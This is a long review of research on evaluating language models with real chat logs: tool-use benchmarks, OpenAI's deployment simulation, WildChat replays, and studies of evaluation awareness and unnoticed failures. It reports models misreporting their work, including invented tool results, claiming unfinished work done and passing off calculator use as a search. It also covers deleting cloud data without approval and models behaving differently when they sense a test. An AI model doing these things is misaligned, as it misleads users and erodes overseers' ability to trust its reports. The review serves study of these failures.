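WildToolBench tests whether models can use tools, such as a program that looks up the weather. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied real logs for habits that make users hard to serve, and found that users combine several simple requests in one message, leave out information they gave earlier, and switch between giving tasks, asking questions and chatting. Yu and colleagues then had language models write new dialogues with these habits, using samples from the logs as examples. People checked the dialogues and marked the correct tool calls.

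The benchmark has 256 dialogues with four tasks each, for a total of 1,024 tasks, which happens to be the same number as in WildBench. To grade the tool calls, a program lists every valid order in which a model could make them and checks whether the model followed one, so this step needs no LLM judge.

None of the 57 models tested got more than 15% of the dialogues right, but a dialogue counts only if the model gets all four of its tasks right. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking, completed 61% of individual tasks and 14.45% of dialogues. If success on each task were independent, a model with a 61% success rate would complete all four 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of the time. GPT-5's results fit the same pattern, with 49% of tasks and 5.9% of dialogues. The leading models in the published results date from 2025 or earlier, so the 15% ceiling is weak evidence about current models.

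Yu and colleagues say their scenarios follow the same distribution as real logs. But they also balanced four types of task, including one in which the model should ask for clarification, and there is no reason to think real users produce these types in equal numbers. Balancing makes the types easier to compare. For example, Gemini 2.0 Thinking was right on 95% of the tasks that needed no tool, but only 40% of those that needed several tool calls. It also makes the overall score depend on the mix the designers chose.

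OpenAI moved further from conversation logs with *LifeVal* (November 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding childcare or dealing with government paperwork. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), OpenAI started with two surveys of how people spend their time, one American and one international. It then asked 3,995 people how much they would want a personal assistant's help with various tasks, and ended up with 169 tasks.

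This approach can find tasks that logs miss, because logs contain only what people already think of asking a chatbot. Someone who doesn't expect a chatbot to fill in a benefits form won't ask it to. But saying in a survey that you want help is different from asking for it, and people may describe a task more neatly to a pollster than to a chatbot. The published examples are also very American, including an application for food assistance in Texas.

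OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3%, and its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 80.6%. Most of that gain came with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 had already reached 80.0%. These scores are average rewards, which may include partial credit, so GPT-6 Astra may not have completed 80.6% of the tasks. PyTorchKR points out that outsiders can't reproduce the scores because OpenAI has not published the full list of tasks.

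凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives more detail from OpenAI's technical paper, though its tone is sensational and it counts 148 tasks instead of 169. It describes two graders based on GPT-5.6, one that checks whether the model did the work and one that gives a score of zero if the model cheated. According to the article, the tests also give models access to real users' ChatGPT histories, so that a model planning dinner can find an allergy the user mentioned months earlier. If so, LifeVal does use conversation logs, but as background for its tasks rather than as a source of them.

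### What the selection rules have in common

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Selection rule | Grader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Chatbot Arena | Seven qualities, two prompts per topic | LLM judge comparing with a baseline | Later turns, vague or simple requests |
| Prosa | WildChat | Six filters, including difficulty and clarity | LLM judge with yes-or-no criteria | Easy or unclear requests, redacted conversations |
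| ExpectBench | WildChat | Long first reply, informative follow-ups | GPT-4o, 1 to 5 per criterion | Coding, mathematics, users who never replied |
| WildToolBench | New dialogues modelled on logs | Three habits of real users, balanced task types | Match with correct tool calls | Users' own words and their natural mix of tasks |
| LifeVal | Time-use surveys and a poll | Tasks people want an assistant to do | Two LLM judges | Tasks at work |

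All five benchmarks are meant to contain tasks that can be graded and that models could fail. Arena-Hard and Prosa select for difficulty directly. ExpectBench has no difficulty filter, but it includes a conversation only if the user asked for something more after the first reply, which leaves out requests that the chatbot satisfied at once. These choices help rank models, but the remaining tasks are no longer a random sample of what people ask.

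Prosa's difficulty filter removed 677 of 2,097 conversations (32%), which could noticeably change a model's score. Suppose a model would meet 95% of the criteria on the easy conversations that were removed and meets 70% on the rest. It would score 70% on the filtered benchmark but about 78% on all 2,097 conversations. A second model could also score 70% after filtering but do much worse on the easy conversations, and the benchmark would not detect the difference.

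Statisticians can often correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to the cases that were less likely to be chosen, as Chiang and colleagues do with the pairs of models in Chatbot Arena. Weighting doesn't work here because the filter removes every easy request, and researchers can't learn how a model handles easy requests by reweighting the hard ones. To estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, they need a sample that hasn't been filtered for difficulty, such as the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll replayed to newer models.

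## Do public conversations predict how a model behaves in real use?

OpenAI estimates how often a new model will fail in ordinary use by replaying unfiltered conversations to it before release, a method it calls deployment simulation. After release, it can check the estimates against production traffic, which is users' actual conversations with the model. In 2026 it also replayed public WildChat conversations and compared the results with the same production traffic. Because that traffic is private, only OpenAI could make the comparison, and outsiders cannot check its measurements.

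### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent conversations with an existing model, picked user messages uniformly at random and deleted everything after each chosen message. This left a prefix like the one in WildBench's spreadsheet task, except that nobody had checked whether the request was difficult, clear or sensible. The new model then wrote the next reply.

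An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues then finalised the instructions for an LLM judge, GPT-5 Thinking, which checked each reply for 20 categories of failure. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or graphic violence. The other nine included inventing a tool's results and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. After the release, they ran the judge with the same instructions on the new model's production traffic.

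To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, Williams and colleagues had it continue conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. For each category, they used the share of these replies that the judge flagged to predict the share it would flag in GPT-5.4's own production traffic.

The simulations covered only one reply per conversation. Real users would respond, and problems might appear in later turns, but simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

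The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. These versions reason at length before answering. The study excluded business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and conversations with file attachments, so "real use" here means a large part of ChatGPT's text conversations. The study also relied on the judge to identify failures, so the forecast could look perfect even if the judge missed half of all deception in both the simulation and the real traffic.

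### How good were the forecasts?

Most of these failures are rare. In GPT-5.4's production traffic, the judge flagged harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 replies and help with violent wrongdoing in about 16. A developer deciding whether to release a model would first want to know if these rates will rise or fall.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts from deployment simulation with those from Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test made of production prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The test covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 comparisons the gap was smaller, with 20 correct predictions for deployment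 simulation and 16 for Challenging Prompts.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict the direction of change, and Williams and colleagues counted these cases as errors. In the ten cases where both methods made a prediction, simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven, but ten cases are too few to say how much better simulation is. Simulation could also make predictions about extremism, which is a real advantage because a test that every model passes can't warn of a change.

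Simulation also estimates the rates themselves. Across the 20 categories and three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate is high or low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a forecast of 15 per 100,000 would mean a true rate of about 10 or 22 per 100,000.

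These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some failures are always much more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. The simplest such forecast is that nothing will change. The rates that Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's production rates. Both have a median error of about 1.5.

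The formal comparison also found no overall gain. Before looking at GPT-5.4's production results, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count. If the judge flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where lower is better. Simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence that simulation was better).

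A few common failures decide this result, because the score gives them far more weight than rare ones. One is "fabricated facts", where the model presents as true something that its own reasoning indicates is false. Simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.2's rate was 268, and the real rate was 322. Without this category, simulation would have had the better average. But much of its good performance elsewhere comes from "lying about tools", where it predicted 198 cases, the real rate was 207, and GPT-5.2's was only 65. One release and 20 categories were therefore not enough to establish an advantage for simulation, but the test doesn't show that simulation is useless.

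Williams and colleagues stress that simulation did better in the categories that mattered. It was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable ones. Dividing the categories this way favours simulation, because the old rate is bound to be wrong where rates changed a lot and nearly right where they did not. Before a release, nobody knows which categories will change. A developer could reasonably start from the old rate and investigate any category where simulation predicts a large change.

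Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after GPT-5.4's release but before anyone on the team had seen the results. They later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which had made simulation look better. They also corrected a mistake that had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates. After the corrections, simulation still estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but they say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all three versions.

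### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two parts:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

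The first bracket measures the error from using old conversations, because the model and the replay environment are the same and only the source of the prefixes differs. The second measures the error from the replay environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two errors can cancel. If old conversations halved the rate of a failure and the replay environment doubled it, the forecast would look perfect.

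The largest errors came mostly from the environment. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues mainly blame the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed it. This is encouraging because developers have more control over their own software than over changes in users' habits.

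User habits and system settings change even between releases. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, so user behaviour may not be the main cause of this variation. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from the whole period of the previous release and now think the latest weeks would have been better.

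OpenAI has yet to publish a full check of a later forecast. In the GPT-5.6 system card, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI says it had changed the simulation too much to validate its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. It did replay GPT-5.5's own conversations to GPT-5.5, and the median environment error was again a factor of 1.5.

The environment is hardest to reproduce when the model works as an agent, because a coding task can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites. Letting an unreleased model run these commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the commands' results. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past commands and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000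 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

A simulation of this kind predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI then found increases of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a later simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that these results are mainly about risks inside the company, since its employees use Codex differently from outside customers.

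Replay provides little information about very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Replaying WildChat instead

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's recent conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether the public WildChat dataset could serve as a substitute. They randomly sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each write a new final reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies on 19 categories of failure. Sheahan and Carroll compared the failure rates with estimates from at least roughly 200,000 production conversations per model.

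Predictions from WildChat conversations were within a factor of about three of the real rate on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. If a WildChat replay gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate is probably between 1 and 110. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. The predictions were this close even though the conversations were two to three years older than the traffic they were used to predict, and the users had agreed to publication, which may have kept them from asking about sensitive matters.

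Predictions from public conversations can separate common failures from rare ones, because failure rates span four orders of magnitude. They are seldom precise enough to show what a new release will change, since most of the changes between OpenAI's models were smaller than threefold. Errors that affect every model equally would cancel when comparing models, but Williams and colleagues found that predictions from WildChat were correct about which of two models would fail less often in a category only 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In their analysis of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

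Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, though a judge may need it to tell a lie from an honest mistake. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without the reasoning, and the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the judge has to know how sure the model was.

Sheahan and Carroll report that WildChat's prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six categories of failure they associate with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, than for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6-fold across the eight misalignment categories, which include all six. They presumably calculated the two figures differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction makes sense. Someone chatting with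 GPT-3.5 in 2023 could not ask it to search the web or run a long task, so few prefixes from those chats give a newer model an occasion to misreport such work.

The study also can't show whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, whose replies appear in the prefixes, and the production traffic came from ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues urge other developers to run the same check on their own traffic.

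### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll didn't have other companies' production data, so they compared WildChat with a very different test, Petri. This Anthropic tool generates artificial multi-turn conversations that try to draw out dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining oversight. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores.

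The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of scores, was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order. For 11 models the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (11 × 120),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The reported value fits a case in which one model moves two places and the two models it passes move one place each.

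Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri results. WildChat results may reflect a broad tendency to behave safely that also shows in high-stakes situations, in which case researchers could learn something about rare, dangerous behaviour from ordinary chats. The more cautious explanation is that common failures, such as making things up or following instructions badly, largely determine Petri's overall score. Both methods would then mostly measure general quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

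Both methods show models improving over time, so they could agree closely even if they did little more than rank newer models above older ones. This more cautious explanation needs fewer assumptions. Comparing models of similar age, or checking whether WildChat predicts Petri's scores for deception and sabotage separately, would be more informative. Release dates also affected the comparison directly, because Sheahan and Carroll had to use them to infer which models some unlabelled points on the Petri chart represented.

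A smaller concern is that the judge, an OpenAI model, might have been biased towards OpenAI's models, whose style and rules it shares. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking of the 15 models, but o3 is also from OpenAI and may have the same bias.

### Whose conversations are in WildChat?

About 67% of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. A lone "Hi" gives a model little opportunity to misbehave, so including such conversations lowers most failure rates. Greetings are also hard to grade. When Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled 300 WildChat conversations by whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, they agreed on only 62%, largely because one counted a polite answer to "Hi" as a completed task and the other didn't.

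To find out how typical WildChat's users were, Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. They divided both groups by how many days each person used the service. The table shows the topics of the least active users, who used it on at most ten days.

| Topic | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
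| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional visitors used it much as Copilot's most active users use Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson measured how much the groups' topics differed with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from WildChat was 0.28 for Copilot's least active users and 0.19 for its most active ones. They suggest that WildChat attracted experienced users because people found it through Hugging Face, a site for AI developers. Copilot is not a neutral standard either, because it was attached to a search engine, which probably explains why so many of its users wanted to look something up.

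A skewed mix of topics can distort failure rates, though perhaps only modestly. Suppose a failure occurs in 100 of every 100,000 programming conversations and 10 of every 100,000 others. With Copilot's share of programming, the overall rate would be about 15 per 100,000, and with WildChat's it would be about 23. That is a 1.6-fold error, even though the failure is ten times as common in programming. Researchers who knew the right shares could correct it by reweighting the topics, but reweighting can't make up for what WildChat lacks altogether, such as attached files or long tasks for agents.

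Automated use is a bigger problem in the larger edition, WildChat-4.8M. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of its conversations were templated, meaning that at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. The most common template, which told the model to play a character called Zexy in a chat group for the game Blockman Go, accounts for about 200,000 conversations. Nine of the ten most common templates appeared in bursts after September 2024. The other one asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney and makes up 4.55% of the dataset. Sheahan and Carroll's sample comes from the original WildChat, which ends in May 2024, so it avoids the bursts but probably not the Midjourney requests. Removing templated conversations shrank the spikes in traffic by more than half, but the number of conversations stayed abnormally high, so Hicke and Tomlinson excluded the later months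 altogether.

Researchers also can't easily tell how many people are behind the conversations. WildChat identifies visitors only by a scrambled internet address, so one person with a phone and a laptop may be counted as two users, and everyone in an office may be counted as one. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks, which accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. This uncertainty also affects WildBench's limit of one conversation per device and any attempt to give each person equal weight.

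### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Replay may also have an advantage over tests that researchers write themselves, because a prefix from a real conversation should contain fewer signs of a test. A model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI noted in a 2026 post that such awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

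To check whether GPT-5.2 could recognize evaluations, Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of the model complete conversations and asked it whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

The copy labelled 5.4% of real production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For conventional tests, including sets of mathematics and programming problems, it did so 98.9% to 100% of the time. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of production conversations but in 62% to 76% of conversations from alignment tests. On all three measures, the rates in simulated and real traffic differed by at most a factor of 2.6.

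The few production conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. One reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* added that models also mention being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. This happens in both real and simulated conversations.

The copy's reasoning suggested that it recognised conventional tests mainly by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. So it is unclear whether models detect that someone is testing them or only that a prompt looks like a benchmark question. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated these possibilities for a related method. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity,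 to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. But test prompts usually come from benchmarks with a rigid layout and ordinary prompts from chats, so a probe can succeed by learning the layout alone.

Devbunova used prompts from tests and from ordinary use, each in both a benchmark layout and a casual one. To give ordinary requests a benchmark layout, she had a language model rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems. For casual test prompts, she used the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning. She matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the unaltered ShareGPT messages. She then trained two probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. She trained one in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual chats only, and the other on all four kinds of prompt.

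| Prompts | Usual probe: labelled as tests | Probe trained on all four kinds: labelled as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark layout | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual layout | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, casual layout | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the layout and almost nothing else. It still labelled nearly all casual requests as ordinary use when they were rewritten in formal, academic language with their structure unchanged, so tone was not the cause. The probe trained on all four kinds did far better, which suggests that the model's activity contains information about more than layout. That result is less certain, because the opening line of a MuTual dialogue is hardly recognisable as a test, and the second probe may have learned to tell MuTual's dialogues from ShareGPT's requests by their content. Devbunova acknowledges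 that some of the datasets are only stand-ins and that she studied a single model.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 37 open models and asked the models themselves to classify conversations as tests or ordinary use. They measured success by the chance that a model gives a random test prompt a higher score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a standard set of chat transcripts, the best model reached 0.714, below the 0.819 that earlier researchers found for people. On Devbunova's prompts, the best result was 0.622, and some models that had done fairly well on the transcripts fell to about 0.5, so much of their apparent awareness had been sensitivity to layout.

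Nayan and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on held-out questions, reworded in ways that ruined some models' answers. The probes still scored at least 0.98, so the models' internal activity kept information that their answers didn't reflect. Unlike Devbunova, they didn't swap layouts between test and ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't show what that information was. Across six measures of awareness, only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave as it would with real users.

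Signs of a test can change a model's behaviour, but so can a claim that the situation is real. Models complied with harmful requests 4.8 percentage points less often on average when Nayan and colleagues added a statement that a grader would assess the response. A statement that the situation was real reduced compliance by 5.8 points. Both statements may have made the models more cautious, whether or not they recognised a test.

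Replay avoids much of this problem under either interpretation, because most ordinary conversations aren't laid out like a benchmark and don't mention a grader. But Williams and colleagues measured awareness only on recent ChatGPT traffic, and WildChat may differ. Its prefixes contain GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies from 2023 and 2024, which a newer model might take as a sign that the conversation isn't live.

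## What failures do real conversations bring to light?

Researchers can't forecast how often a failure will occur until someone has thought to look for it. A tester who writes prompts to check whether a model flatters its users will learn how often it does, but probably nothing about failures that nobody has imagined. OpenAI counts this among the main weaknesses of conventional tests, because testers must know which harm to measure and build a new test for each new kind of misbehaviour. Conversation logs help because users have their own purposes and put models in situations that no tester planned. Researchers can examine the replies and then name the failures they find.

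Researchers can examine the replies stored in the log or have a newer model reply to the same prefixes. Examining stored replies produced a catalogue of failures that users never complained about, and replaying prefixes can expose a strange recurring behavior in GPT-5.1.

### Failures that users did not mention

Potts and Sudhof wanted to know how often a conversation goes wrong without any sign from the user. They call this an invisible failure. Someone who asked for the G20 essay and got one with invented trade figures might hand it in and never complain. A company that tracked only complaints would count that conversation as a success.

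Potts and Sudhof have produced two versions of the study. For the earlier one, they took a 55% sample of WildChat's 478,498 English conversations. They then removed conversations classed as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, which were mostly attempts to get around the chatbot's rules, sexual requests and prompts too ambiguous to categorise. They also set aside 28,141 conversations in which the chatbot had refused at once, leaving 168,563. The current version uses 100,000 conversations. Removing the most ambiguous prompts may hide some failures, because a chatbot that guesses what an unclear request means is likely to be wrong.

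In the earlier version, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each conversation an overall grade and any of 28 tags that applied, such as "the user corrected the chatbot" or "the chatbot contradicted itself". It had to point to the text that justified each tag. A conversation counted as a failure if Sonnet tagged the user's goal as unmet. The failure was invisible if the conversation also had no tag for an open sign of trouble, such as a correction or complaint. Potts and Sudhof then sorted the invisible failures into eight types by their other tags. In the current version, a language model assigns the types from written definitions.

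| Type | What happens | Agreement between two models (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The chatbot states something false with certainty and the user accepts it | 0.70 |
| Silent mismatch | The reply is plausible but serves a different goal from the user's | 0.60 |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to the original goal | 0.32 |
| Death spiral | The chatbot keeps giving much the same output despite feedback | 0.77 |
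| Contradiction unravel | The chatbot reverses an earlier statement without saying so | 0.65 |
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved | 0.59 |
| Partial recovery | Someone corrects the course, but the user gets only part of what they wanted | 0.28 |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal is unmet and no other type explains why | 0.73 |

The reported share of failures that were invisible is nearly the same in both versions, at 78% in the earlier one and 79% in the current one. But the reported share of conversations that failed at all differs widely, from 18% in the earlier version to 63% in the current one.

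A broader definition of failure probably explains part of the rise. In the earlier version, a conversation was graded "acceptable" if the user got something usable despite a problem, such as a 100-word summary when they had asked for 50 words. The current instructions reserve "no failure" mainly for conversations that would be graded "good". But only 37% of conversations in the earlier version fell below "good", so the broader definition can't explain the whole increase unless the grading also became stricter. The 18% and 63% figures for GPT-4 both depend on what counted as a failure, so anyone who quotes either one should also give the definition used.

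The frequencies of the types are just as sensitive to the labelling. In the earlier version, drift was the most common type, followed by the confidence trap. Each appeared in more than 22% of failed conversations, outnumbering all 6,582 visible failures combined. A conversation can belong to several types. Mystery failures came third, and walkaways made up only 5.9%.

Drift seems to be much rarer in the current version, as the check on the labels shows. Two models labelled the same conversations, and Potts and Sudhof measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

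κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the models agreed and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For drift, the models agreed on 93% of conversations, yet κ was only 0.32. This implies that p_e was about 0.90, which is what one would expect if each model applied the label to 5% or 6% of conversations and mostly agreed by both saying no. In the earlier version, Sonnet had tagged 17.9% of conversations as drifting off topic.

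### How far can the labels be trusted?

The models agreed more closely on the broader question of whether a conversation contained a visible failure, an invisible one, both or neither, with a κ of 0.77 when they had both the conversation and a list of signals already extracted from it. κ fell to 0.62 with the conversation alone and rose to 0.84 with the list alone, presumably because the models were working from the same list. This agreement shows that they sorted the conversations consistently, but not whether the list was right.

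The list mattered most for identifying walkaways. Without it, the two models agreed on whether a conversation was a walkaway only 49% of the time, which is understandable because the definition depends on a message the user did not send.

Potts and Sudhof also checked the labels for the earlier version. They adjusted the instructions over three rounds against 60 conversations reviewed by hand, and then each read 100 conversations alongside Sonnet's analyses. They said the labels were high quality and that Sonnet caught problems they tended to miss. This is encouraging, but people are more likely to agree with a label they have already seen than to reach the same one on their own. Labelling the conversations before seeing Sonnet's analyses would have been a harder test.

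Users may also have noticed failures that they did not mention. Most of the conversations have only one user message, so the log cannot show how the user reacted to the reply. The user may have spotted the mistake and fixed it, started a new conversation or gone to a search engine. Among conversations with at least two user messages, the invisible share falls to 50% in the current version. That is still a lot, and it better measures how often users who wrote again let a failure pass.

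How often users complain also depends on the subject. Visible failures were unusually common in software development, and Potts and Sudhof suggest this is because code is easy to check and programmers tend to object. A low rate of complaints about history essays may therefore mean only that few users checked the facts.

### Do the old failures still matter?

The stored replies date from 2023 and 2024, so the failure rates are historical, though the types of failure could last longer. To find out, Potts and Sudhof had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, examine 1,044 of the failures in the earlier version. Opus confirmed 93% of the usable cases as failures and rated another 2% as plausible. This check could detect false alarms but not failures that Sonnet had missed.

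Opus then classified each failure by whether it came from a lack of ability or from how the chatbot handled the exchange. It labeled ability the primary cause in 7% of cases, handling the primary cause in 58%, and both substantial causes in 33%. Most often, in 79% of cases, the chatbot wrote an answer when it should have asked a question or pointed out an ambiguity. Opus labeled ability the primary cause in 20% of visible failures but only 1% of walkaways.

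Opus also judged that 94% of the failures would persist with a substantially more capable model. This figure deserves little weight because it is one model's judgment about a hypothetical, and in nearly all of these cases it answered "probably" rather than "definitely".

There is better evidence that at least the most common pattern has survived. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2. OpenAI lists poorer context-seeking when information may be missing as one of the model's main weaknesses. So a model two years newer than those in WildChat can still answer too soon, at least about health. But training a model to ask more questions has its own drawback. OpenAI also tracks "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for needless confirmation instead of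 doing the task.

### Calculator hacking

A newer model can also fail in ways that no older model did, and stored replies from older models don't show these failures. Calculator hacking, in which a model passes off browser arithmetic as a search, appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, or earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking was the highest OpenAI reported for any misaligned behaviour in its study of these releases.

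A tester could easily write prompts to check whether a model invents search results, but would be unlikely to think of checking whether it passes off arithmetic as a search, a behavior called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 continue older conversations, and their automated audit of the replies would have found calculator hacking before the model's release. It was the only significant new misalignment that they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

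This is a single success, and the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the test. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence because calculator hacking was relatively common. The same audit might have missed a rarer or subtler failure.

Public logs can expose the behaviour too. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1, when given WildChat prefixes, engaged in calculator hacking about as often as in real use. The old replies in those prefixes contain no examples of the behaviour for GPT-5.1 to copy. Researchers can therefore use a log to find a failure that never occurred in it, as long as the old requests still give the new model an opportunity to fail.

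The same holds, less strongly, for other failures. For each of 18 categories, Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models by their failure rate on WildChat and again by their rate in production. The average rank correlation was 0.57, well above chance. The WildChat results therefore reflected differences between the models, not only the old conversations or the judge's habits.

Finding a failure is easier than forecasting its rate. OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking when it prepared GPT-5.4, and tracked it in the system card as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". From the simulations, OpenAI concluded in the card that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely. In production, calculator hacking tripled, from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 35.2 with GPT-5.4. The forecast by Williams and colleagues that was 21 times too low was therefore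 also wrong about the direction of change.

### How rare a failure can a sample reveal?

If a failure affects a share p of replies, and a researcher examines n replies to independently chosen prefixes, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of replies, the chance that none of n replies contains it is (1 − p)^n. Sheahan and Carroll give the example of a failure with a true rate of 0.003%, or three in 100,000. With 100,000 conversations, the chance of missing it is 0.99997^100,000, or about 0.05, so the chance of seeing at least one case is about 95%.

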